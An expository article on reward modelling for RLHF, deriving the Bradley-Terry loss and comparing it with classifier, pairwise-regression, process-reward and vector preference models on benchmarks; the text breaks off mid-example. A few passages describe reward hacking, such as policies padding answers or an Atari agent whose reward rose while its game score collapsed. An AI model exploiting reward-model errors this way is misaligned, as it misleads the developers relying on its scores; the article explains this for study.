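# Inductive biases in preference modelling: how training objectives encode that one response is preferred over another

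## How a preference between two responses becomes a training objective

Reward modelling turns human judgements of an AI system's output into a numerical score that a training algorithm can maximise. Developers of large language models use it where nobody can write down a test for a good answer, for example when judging which of two explanations is clearer. People compare pairs of responses, a neural network learns to assign scores that agree with their comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

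The scoring network, called the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to track how much people prefer that response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which engineers attach a small linear layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's internal representation at the end of the response into the score. During reinforcement learning, the score stands in for human judgement because the language model being trained produces far more responses than people could read. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers.

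Training starts from records that each hold a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. The preferred response is called chosen and the other rejected. Annotators often give more detailed grades. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which Anthropic used for early Claude models. He adds that almost everyone reduces such grades to chosen and rejected before training.

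Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes an annotator who compares two answers to a medical question and picks a cautious one over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the annotator valued caution or brevity, or how the same person would compare two longer answers. Many scoring functions fit the same labels but differ on new responses. An inductive bias is an assumption in the objective, architecture or training procedure that determines how a model generalises where the data are consistent with more than one answer.

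*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda mainly from DeepMind, argued early on that reward models depend on the choice of inductive bias. Leike and colleagues noted that a lookup table could serve as the reward model if there were unlimited data from the right distribution. In practice, labelling budgets cover only a tiny part of what an agent might do, so the model has to extrapolate. They gave examples from network design. Convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at every position in an image, far outperform plain multilayer networks in computer vision because moving a cat within a picture does not change what it is. Network design can also make extrapolation worse. Networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, a standard component of deep networks, extrapolate along straight lines far from their training data,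 so the estimated reward tends towards plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme. Leike and colleagues also took adversarial examples (inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to fail) as a sign that more labels might not be enough, and that designers might have to supply the right inductive bias themselves.

They named architecture, activation functions and training procedure as possible sources of such a bias. The training objective is another, and it is influential for reward models because a label of chosen or rejected gives so little information. Whether an objective's assumption is a good one has to be tested empirically. The informative tests use prompts and responses unlike those in the training data, because several incompatible assumptions can fit familiar data about equally well.

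### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The standard objective comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for analysing experiments in which people compare items two at a time and no natural measuring scale exists. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to sensory testing, where judging is easier if a person faces only a few samples at once. He also noted that Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the model first, in 1929, for chess competitions.

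Each item i gets a positive number p_i, its worth, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is item i's share of their combined worth:

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Multiplying every worth by the same constant leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so t items need only t − 1 free parameters. A model with a separate probability for each pair would need t(t − 1)/2. For 100 items, that is 99 parameters compared with 4,950.

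A taste test that Bradley worked through shows the benefit and the drawback of this saving. Judges made 372 comparisons among four variants of a product, but nobody compared variant 3 with variant 4. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer variant 3 to variant 4 with probability 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or about 0.62. This prediction depends on how the two variants fared against the others and on the assumption that one number per variant is enough. A test of fit gave Bradley no reason to doubt the assumption in this case, and he reported that the model usually fitted well in food and consumer testing. Where it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges responded to that characteristic whenever the item appeared.

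A reward model uses the same formula with two changes. Worths must be positive while a network's output can be any number, so the worth becomes the exponential of a score, p = e^r. And in place of a fixed list of items there is a network that computes the score from the text of the prompt and response, so it can score a response that no one has ever compared with anything. Let r₁ be the score of the chosen response and r₀ the score of the rejected one. Dividing top and bottom by e^r₁ gives

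P(chosen preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)) = σ(r₁ − r₀)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r₁ − r₀ is the reward gap, written Δ from here on.

Engineers then fit the network by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the parameters under which the recorded preferences are most probable. If the records are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per record. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Each record contributes

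L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^−Δ)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, which Zhao describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula assumes, before any data is used, that each response can be given a single score, whatever mix of accuracy, tone, length and caution made people like it. It also assumes that the same score applies when the response is compared with any other response to that prompt.

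The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Zhao proves in one line that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. If a recipe scores 3 and a proof written for another prompt scores 2, we cannot conclude from the scores which is better.

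Swapping the two responses changes the predicted probability to its complement, since σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ). If the model predicts 0.8 for A over B, it must predict 0.2 for B over A. It therefore assigns no probability to a tie and cannot represent an annotator's tendency to favour whichever response is shown first.

The model's preferences are also transitive, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The requirement is stricter than transitivity, because differences between scores add. If the model predicts a 75% preference for A over B, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the same for B over C, it must predict odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. Real preferences can form cycles, which the model can't reproduce with a single score for each response.

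The choice of the sigmoid matters less. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal distribution in its place, and Bradley reported that the two give very similar results in applications.

### The error weight

During training an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. How strongly one pair pulls on the parameters depends on the slope of its loss at the current gap. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so

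dL/dΔ = −σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / σ(Δ) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the parameters is

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (∇r₁ − ∇r₀)

A step against this gradient raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one and is scaled by 1 − σ(Δ). This factor, the error weight, is one minus the model's predicted probability of the recorded preference. Zhao derives a multiplier of the same form for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

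| Reward gap | Model's predicted probability of the recorded preference | Loss | Error weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 points gets about 7.4 times as much weight in the gradient as one it ranks correctly by 2 points. This ratio follows from the logarithm and sigmoid in the loss and is not set by hand. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model currently gets wrong, which is sensible as long as the labels are right. But the loss treats a mislabelled pair the same way as a hard one. If the model correctly scores one response 2 points above another and the label reverses them, the gap for that pair is −2 and the faulty label gets the large weight.

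### What happens when annotators disagree

People do give different answers to the same comparison. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers response A to response B and the rest prefer B. Let Δ now be the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss over annotators is

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

Records in favour of A contribute −q(1 − σ(Δ)) to the slope, and records in favour of B contribute (1 − q)σ(Δ). The sum simplifies to σ(Δ) − q. While the model's predicted probability lies below the rate among annotators, training widens the gap, and above that rate training narrows it. The gap comes to rest where σ(Δ) = q, which is

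Δ = log(q / (1 − q))

For q = 0.75 this is log 3, or 1.10. An even split gives a gap of 0, and 90% agreement gives 2.20.

Under this loss, the gap measures how consistently people prefer A, on a log-odds scale. It doesn't directly measure how much better A is. If nine in ten annotators find A slightly better and the rest prefer B, the gap settles at 2.20. If only three in four prefer A, it settles at 1.10, even if they find A much better.

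When the labels are unanimous (q = 1), the slope is σ(Δ) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so training increases the gap without limit. The error weight shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Bradley described the same behaviour in small experiments. He altered the taste-test data so that variants 2 and 3 won every comparison with variants 1 and 4, and the estimated worths of the losers fell to zero, which is an infinite gap on the scale of scores. He regarded such cases as unusual in applications, but they are common in reward modelling because many datasets contain only one label per pair, and a single label is always unanimous.

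Other factors then have to limit the gap. All pairs share the network's parameters, so opposite labels on two similar pairs limit the gap on each, much as two annotators disagreeing about one pair would. Engineers also stop training early. Lambert describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting, although Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that training for longer can help. The final gap on a pair with a clean label therefore depends partly on the learning rate and the stopping time, which have nothing to do with the annotators.

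Averaging over people assumes that one set of scores can represent them all. In an example from the original 1952 work that Bradley retells, two judges tasted pork roasts from hogs on three diets. The first judge picked diet 1 in only one of ten comparisons, the second in seven of ten. Scores fitted to their pooled records describe neither judge. They give diet 1 the lowest worth of the three, although it was the second judge's favourite, and make the diets look much closer together than the first judge found them. Bradley traced most of the variation to the disagreement between the judges.

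### Three quantities that look like weights

Writers on reward models use "weight" loosely, and three quantities are easy to confuse. The error weight, 1 − σ(Δ), depends on the model's current scores and changes at every training step. The annotators' preference probability, q, determines the score gap Δ at which conflicting records balance, but it doesn't appear in the loss of an individual record unless a designer includes an estimate of it as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. The pair weight, v, is a factor by which a designer multiplies a pair's loss, for instance because the label seems especially trustworthy. The gradient of that loss with respect to Δ then has magnitude v(1 − σ(Δ)).

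If every record of an isolated pair has the same weight v, the expected slope becomes v(σ(Δ) − q), which is zero at the same gap as before. A uniform weight matters only when pairs share parameters, where it changes how much each pair influences them. If only the records that favour A are weighted, the slope is instead zero at a gap of log(vq / (1 − q)). A weight of 3 on one side of an evenly split pair then has the same effect as 75% agreement among annotators. Weighting records by how strongly people felt therefore also changes the probability the model predicts for pairs where only one side is weighted.

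### How researchers measure generalisation

The basic measure is ranking accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Researchers can compute it on pairs held out from the training dataset, but those come from the same annotators and kinds of prompt, so a good result is weak evidence of how the model will do on unfamiliar material. Public benchmarks provide pairs from other sources.

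*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a collection of prompts with chosen and rejected responses in chat, reasoning and safety, some deliberately outside the usual training distribution. It includes pairs of correct and buggy code, for example. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench tests sensitivity to subtle changes in content and robustness to style biases. A reward model that has learned to favour style over content should do badly on it.

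In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from two datasets. The first contains 16,038 votes cast by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, with 32 sampled responses to each and an automatic check of which are correct. The same language model wrote all 32 responses to a prompt, so the reward model has to tell apart answers that can be very similar, even in their mistakes.

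Malik and colleagues made the task harder in RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user queries that had not appeared in earlier evaluations. In most domains the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. The Ties domain measures more than ranking accuracy, using questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" that have several equally good answers. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. This is valuable for comparing training objectives, since many of them differ mainly in how large they make the gaps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still used both PPE and RewardBench 2 to test a new design in September 2026.

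The benchmarks sometimes rank the same reward models differently. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model beat its 8-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2, 75.8 to 73.1, but Frick and colleagues found that the larger model scored lower on PPE's correctness pairs, 56% to 61%. An improvement of two or three points on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an objective generalises better.

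Best-of-N selection tests a reward model in a way that is closer to actual use. A language model samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the researcher checks the quality of the top-scoring one. Frick and colleagues measured this quality as N rose from 1 to 32. A larger N makes it more likely that the samples include a correct answer, but also that they include a response that exploits an error in the reward model. On a set of coding problems, many reward models began to pick worse answers as N grew. A few responses scored far too highly can cause this without lowering ranking accuracy much, because best-of-N selection favours responses that the reward model overrates.

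### Why ranking accuracy may not predict results after reinforcement learning

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of the reward gap, and best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. In the usual set-up, the language model is trained to maximise the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model, generally its own earlier version. Zhao shows that the ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales. The odds between two responses therefore change by a factor of e^(Δ/β). With β = 1, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds by 3, and a gap of 4 multiplies them by about 55. Ranking accuracy counts each of these as one correctly ordered pair, so two objectives can have the same accuracy and still produce quite different language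 models.

Reinforcement learning also changes which responses the reward model has to score. As the language model improves its score, it moves towards responses that were rare among the labelled pairs, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If annotators preferred detailed answers because the short ones in the dataset left things out, the reward model may score answers higher for being long, and the language model can then learn to pad its answers. Leike and colleagues reproduced an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not reveal this problem, because training moves the agent towards inputs that the set does not contain.

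Lambert, who worked on RewardBench 2, calls reward-model benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and direct evidence that it predicts the quality of the trained language model is mixed. Frick and colleagues used several reward models to train copies of one base language model, then collected human votes on the results through Chatbot Arena. Among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse language models. This suggests that the first RewardBench no longer distinguished good reward models from very good ones, but not that a poor reward model would have worked equally well, since the finding covers only high scorers. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results and give a useful signal for proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, they also report that results after reinforcement learning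 can drop sharply when the reward model and the language model come from different base models, regardless of the benchmark score.

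## Comparing pairs against scoring responses one at a time

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on a pair only through the difference between its two scores. A simpler way to use the same labels is to ignore the pairing, train an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, and use its output as the reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, and the classifier generally did better, even though "chosen" only means better than one particular response and the classifier isn't told which one.

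### Order consistency

Their argument starts from how developers use the scores. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 do the same job as scores of 1, 10 and 1,000. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two prompt-response pairs a and b with true rewards r(a) and r(b), the learned scores r̂ satisfy

(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) · (r(a) − r(b)) > 0

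Nobody observes the true rewards, only annotators' choices, which contain mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to choose correctly the further apart two responses are in true reward, and never do worse than chance. They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with such annotators also orders most pairs correctly. For example, if the model disagrees with the annotators on at most 0.5% of pairs, and the annotators are at least 97.3% accurate on all but a share κ of pairs, then the model orders at least a share 0.7 − κ of pairs correctly. Real labels are much noisier than that, so the guarantee is weak in practice and the case for the classifier rests mainly on the experiments.

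Reinforcement learning requires more than order consistency, because the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Sun and colleagues claim that order is enough for selecting among samples and for contextual bandits (problems with one choice per situation), but they tested only best-of-N.

Still, there is no special reason to trust the Bradley-Terry model on the size of the gaps either. The longer first version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which the formula describes annotators exactly. The assumptions are that each response has a fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases towards two responses follows a standard logistic distribution.

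Preference datasets also have far fewer comparisons per response than the model was designed for. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or more than 26,000 per language model. In a typical preference dataset, by contrast, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Nearly all of a reward model's predictions are therefore generalisations from other pairs.

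### A classifier that sees one response

Let r₁ and r₀ now be the classifier's outputs, before the sigmoid, for the chosen and rejected response. Such an output is called a logit. The classifier minimises

L = −log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₀)

while the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₀). If the chosen response gets a positive logit and the rejected one a negative logit, the pair is in the right order. A wrongly ordered pair therefore requires at least one classification error, which gives the bound

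P(pair misordered) ≤ P(chosen response misclassified) + P(rejected response misclassified)

Reducing the two error rates on the right-hand side lowers the upper bound on the left-hand side. The bound can be loose. For example, logits of 3 and 2 are in the correct order but still count as one error.

There is a second reason to expect the right order. Sun and colleagues describe the classifier as learning how likely a response is to win overall, not against a particular opponent. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and every response to a prompt faces rivals drawn at random from the same source. A response with reward r then wins with probability equal to the average of σ(r − r′) over its possible rivals' rewards r′. Every term in the average rises with r, so a better response has a higher chance of winning and, given enough data and a flexible enough classifier, a higher logit.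 The argument fails if the choice of rival depends on the response, for example if strong responses mostly face other strong ones.

The classifier also has a practical advantage. Bradley-Terry training needs a model that scores both responses with the same parameters and learns from the difference between the scores, whereas any off-the-shelf classifier, including an ensemble of decision trees, can learn from single labelled responses. KTO, a method for training language models directly, also works with responses labelled one at a time.

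### Two good answers to an easy prompt

Suppose the prompt asks how many days a leap year has. One response gives 366 and explains where the extra day goes, and the other just gives 366. Both are correct, but the annotator prefers the one with the explanation, so the other is labelled "rejected", the same label that wrong or rude answers get.

Suppose the model currently scores these responses 3 and 2. The table compares this pair with two others that also have a reward gap of 1. The last two columns give the size of the slope of the classifier's loss at each score, which is how strongly the classifier pushes that score.

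| Chosen and rejected score | Bradley-Terry loss | Classifier loss | Upward push on chosen | Downward push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.313 | 2.176 | 0.047 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.313 | 0.948 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| −2 and −3 | 0.313 | 2.176 | 0.881 | 0.047 |

The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in all three rows, and its gradient pushes the two scores apart with a magnitude of 0.269 on each. The classifier's loss for a given gap is lowest when the two scores are symmetric around zero. In the first row, nearly all of the classifier's gradient goes toward lowering the score of a correct answer.

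This matters for features the two responses share. If the model has a feature for "gives the right number", both responses have it, so subtraction removes it from the Bradley-Terry gradient. Training on this pair then changes how the model scores explanations, but not how it scores correctness. In the classifier's gradient the feature appears twice, because the chosen response weakly raises its weight and the rejected response strongly lowers it. The net effect lowers the score the model gives to correct numbers. Pairs in which a right answer beat a wrong one have the opposite effect, and the balance between the two depends on the mix of prompts.

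A sufficiently flexible network can avoid the damage. If it detects from the prompt that most answers are good, it can lower all their scores by the same amount, which preserves the ranking within each prompt. But learning this adjustment takes data and capacity, and the Bradley-Terry loss makes it unnecessary.

### Where the classifier won

Sun and colleagues used two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and sampled responses from three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each. They used open-source reward models instead of human annotators and treated the models' scores as the true rewards, which let them control the noise in the labels. They trained three kinds of small scorer on fixed embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a prompt and response). These were a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry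 loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. Each scorer picked the best of 500 responses to test prompts, and the researchers measured success by how far the open-source reward model's score rose above its score for the base model.

Which method did better depended on how accurate the labels were. Using 40,000 comparisons, Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for people. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. At a fixed, fairly high error rate, the classifiers did better with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons.

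The result under noise is odd because the Bradley-Terry loss was the correct one for these labels. The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true difference in reward and β here sets how reliable they are. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled rewards, so a mismatch between the model and the annotators cannot explain why the loss did worse than a classifier that ignores the pairing. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that the classifier's pull towards zero restrains the scores. That would help when many labels are wrong and hurt when nearly all are right.

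It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary reward models. Developers usually train the whole language model along with its scoring layer, so the representation can adapt to the loss, whereas here it was fixed. The test also resembled the training conditions. Its prompts came from the same two datasets, and the same stand-in annotator supplied both the training labels and the final marks, although picking the top response out of 500 did expose the scorer to unusually high-scoring responses.

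### Comparing answers to different prompts

If a reward model scores every response on one scale, the two responses in a comparison don't mathematically have to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues drew the two prompt-response pairs for each comparison at random from the whole dataset. With 40,000 comparisons and moderate annotator reliability (β = 1), these cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons on both datasets, for all six language models and all three scorers.

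To find out why, they generated ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses, which are similar in quality, and the other pairing the best with the worst. When the pairs were similar, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. Cross-prompt comparisons helped less with the best-and-worst pairs, but did no evident harm. Randomly sampled pairs, the only kind available in practice without a reward model, differed in quality on average by about as much as the similar pairs.

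Part of this gain follows from how the simulation generates errors. At β = 1, the simulated annotator is right 62% of the time when two responses are 0.5 points apart, and 95% of the time when they are 3 points apart. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in score, so their labels tend to be more accurate. It is unclear whether people would also judge these pairs more reliably. The simulated annotator has a score for every response, but a person asked whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof may have no stable answer.

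Comparing responses across prompts also changes what a label means for the classifier. The plain answer about leap years is now compared with responses from the whole dataset, including bad answers to hard questions, and wins most of its comparisons. The responses labelled as chosen are then mostly ones that are good in general. That removes the difficulty in the worked example, but the Bradley-Terry models also improved with cross-prompt data, so it can't fully explain why such data helps.

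Sun and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry network can recover differences in reward as data accumulate, but the error bound grows when the compared responses are far apart in reward, because the sigmoid is flatter there. The same small error in the predicted probability produces an error in the estimated reward gap about 38 times larger when the gap is 5 than when it is 0. Distant pairs are therefore useful for learning which response is better, but not for measuring how much better it is.

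### When subtraction provably helps

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked a related question about numerical rewards, such as human ratings or scores from an automatic checker. A developer can fit each response's rating directly, as some users of the HelpSteer2 dataset do, or fit the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairwise training beat direct regression for mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither was consistently better for Atari games.

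The theory assumes that the reward has two parts:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

Here x is the prompt, a is the response, and f is a function the model can represent. The term b can be any function of the prompt alone, including one the model can't represent. A rater who marks every answer to an easy question generously would contribute to b. The pointwise method minimises the squared error on each rating. The pairwise method minimises the squared error on the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt, so b cancels.

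For a finite family of candidate functions, the main theorem bounds the error in each method's estimate of the differences between responses. Only the pointwise bound includes a term for the model's inability to represent b, and more data does not shrink that term. The pairwise method also benefits more from extra responses per prompt, because the part of its error bound that involves the range of the ratings shrinks with the total number of responses instead of only with the number of prompts.

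Lee and colleagues constructed a case in which the pointwise method fails, because an upper bound alone does not show that it does. The version below rescales the ratings to between 0 and 8 and adds descriptions to make the case concrete.

| Prompt | Rating of detailed answer | Rating of brief answer | Share of sampled answers that are detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |

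Detailed answers are better by 1 on both prompts. But most detailed answers come from the hard prompt, so their average rating is 2.5, while brief answers average 4.5. Suppose there are only two candidate models, both of which ignore the prompt. The first scores detailed answers 1 and brief ones 0, and the second scores them 2.5 and 4.5. The first model has the right preference but a mean squared error of 18, while the second has the wrong preference and an error of 6.75. Pointwise regression therefore selects the second, with probability approaching 1 as the number of prompts grows. The first model predicts the correct difference of 1 between detailed and brief answers, and the second predicts −2, so the pairwise method selects the first once the data contain both kinds of answer to one prompt.

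The failure depends on three conditions: ratings vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to the choice of response, the kinds of response sampled also vary between prompts, and the model cannot represent the variation in ratings between prompts. Pointwise regression would work if a candidate model could add 6 points for the easy prompt.

For linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of features, neither method is always better. Differences between ratings discard their overall level, which can be informative. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a single coefficient determines the rating of every response, so every rating helps to estimate it. A difference helps only if the two responses differ in a particular feature. If 1% of responses have the feature, about 98% of random pairs contribute only noise.

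They tested this trade-off on synthetic data with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. They measured regret, the reward lost by taking the response the model ranks first instead of the best one. In one setting, the responses to a prompt rarely differed in the way that mattered, because the less common kind had only a 2% chance of being sampled. With no prompt-level disturbance, pointwise regression had the lower regret, by 0.004. The pairwise method had the lower regret by 0.019 when the disturbance was half the typical size of the modelled reward, and by 0.25 when it was twice that size. The advantage of pointwise regression was therefore small, except in the extreme case where the relevant kinds of response never appeared together, when its regret was lower by between 0.57 and 0.84.

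The advantage of comparing pairs was also conditional in a test with real text. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets and 1,000 responses to each from a small Llama model, then rated the responses with three existing reward models. They trained linear scorers on 800 prompts and tested them on the other 200. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, the pairwise scorer had clearly lower regret for all three sources of ratings, and at 512 the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer responses the advantage was not reliable across all three, and ordinary preference datasets have only two responses per prompt.

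These results do not contradict the success of Sun and colleagues' classifier, because the two pointwise methods learn from different labels. A rating contains the prompt-level term b, and pointwise regression has to account for it. A chosen or rejected label already comes from a comparison, so when both responses answer the same prompt, half the labels are "chosen" however generous the rater is. This removes b before training starts. The classifier still has the difficulty with shared features shown in the leap-year example. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their trade-off also holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, and whether real rewards split into f and b as the theory requires.

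### False positives when scoring reasoning steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the finished response, and developers often train them one step at a time. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that this makes them too lenient. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset of labelled mathematical reasoning, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, since one bad step spoils an otherwise correct solution. A classifier trained on these steps is therefore trained mostly on positive labels. One such model, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95.4% of correct steps on the benchmark PRMBench but only 30.7% of incorrect ones. This leniency is common but not universal. In the same comparison, GenPRM-7B recognised 73.9% of incorrect steps but only 52.3% of correct ones.

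Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM, a training recipe that applies the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. Existing labels supply about 26,000 pairs. PRISM creates more by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong continuation at the current point, which brings the total to about 220,000. Training then moves gradually from easy pairs to hard ones. With the full recipe, the false-positive rate on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. Agrawal and colleagues also report higher macro F1, which weights correct and incorrect steps equally, and gains of up to 33% in best-of-N selection and 22% when the scores guide the search for a solution.

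What they prove concerns the damage that false positives do. Consider a checker that either accepts or rejects a solution, and suppose that best-of-N picks among the accepted ones. If a share p of solutions is correct, the checker accepts all of them, and it also accepts a share α of the incorrect ones, then the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. With p = 0.3, the limit is 46% for α = 0.5 and 63% for α = 0.25. More samples cannot raise it. A checker that sometimes rejects correct solutions but never accepts incorrect ones approaches 100%, only more slowly.

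The training loss does not appear in the theorem, so the claim that pairwise training lowers α needs separate support. Agrawal and colleagues offer an informal argument and a simulation. In the simulation, two identical networks learned from the same matched pairs, and the one with the Bradley-Terry loss ordered close pairs more accurately. That result concerns ordering, but a false-positive rate also depends on the threshold above which a step counts as correct. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot set this threshold because it leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. The threshold or the model's starting point must therefore have contributed to the fall to 47.1%, along with the loss. The new data may also have contributed, because each matched pair contains one correct and one incorrect step, which removes the 73-to-27 imbalance whichever loss is used.

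The recipe also treats a later step as wrong, which penalises a solver who validly skips ahead, for instance by writing down the root of a quadratic equation without the intermediate algebra. Agrawal and colleagues accept this because they think the model should judge whether a step fits the current point in the argument. They also reason that policy training needs only the correct step to score higher than the incorrect one. Under their own formula for the trained policy, this may not be enough if the reference model favours the incorrect step. If the reference model gives the incorrect step four times the probability of the correct one, a reward gap of 1 with a penalty strength of 1 multiplies the odds of the correct step by 2.7, so the incorrect step is still more likely.

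## Preferences that a single score cannot represent

The Bradley-Terry loss and the classifier both give each response one number, so the preferences they predict always form a ranking. People's combined preferences don't always form one. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, a second in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A single annotator can also produce a cycle by attending to accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

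No set of scores fits a cycle, because the three reward gaps around it sum to zero:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

If annotators favour A over B, B over C and C over A, a single score per response can't represent all three preferences, because the score gaps for the three pairs sum to zero and so can't all be positive. When the preferences are equally strong, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with all three gaps at zero, because the loss is convex and uneven gaps raise its average. The model then predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair, however strong the preferences are.

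Scoring A, B and C as 1, 0 and −1 ranks two of the three pairs correctly, which gives higher ranking accuracy than three equal scores. But if every record follows the cycle, these scores have a total loss of 2.75, compared with 2.08 for equal scores, because the third pair has a gap of −2.

### Replacing the score with a vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that can represent cycles. The network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each response instead of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, a and b, and the log-odds that annotators prefer response i to response j are

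s(i, j) = a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j

The predicted preference probability is σ(s(i, j)). Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities for the two orders sum to 1. For longer vectors, the model splits the entries into pairs, applies the formula to each pair and adds the results.

If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the score. Letting b vary makes cycles possible. Take three vectors of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart:

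A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

s(A, B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

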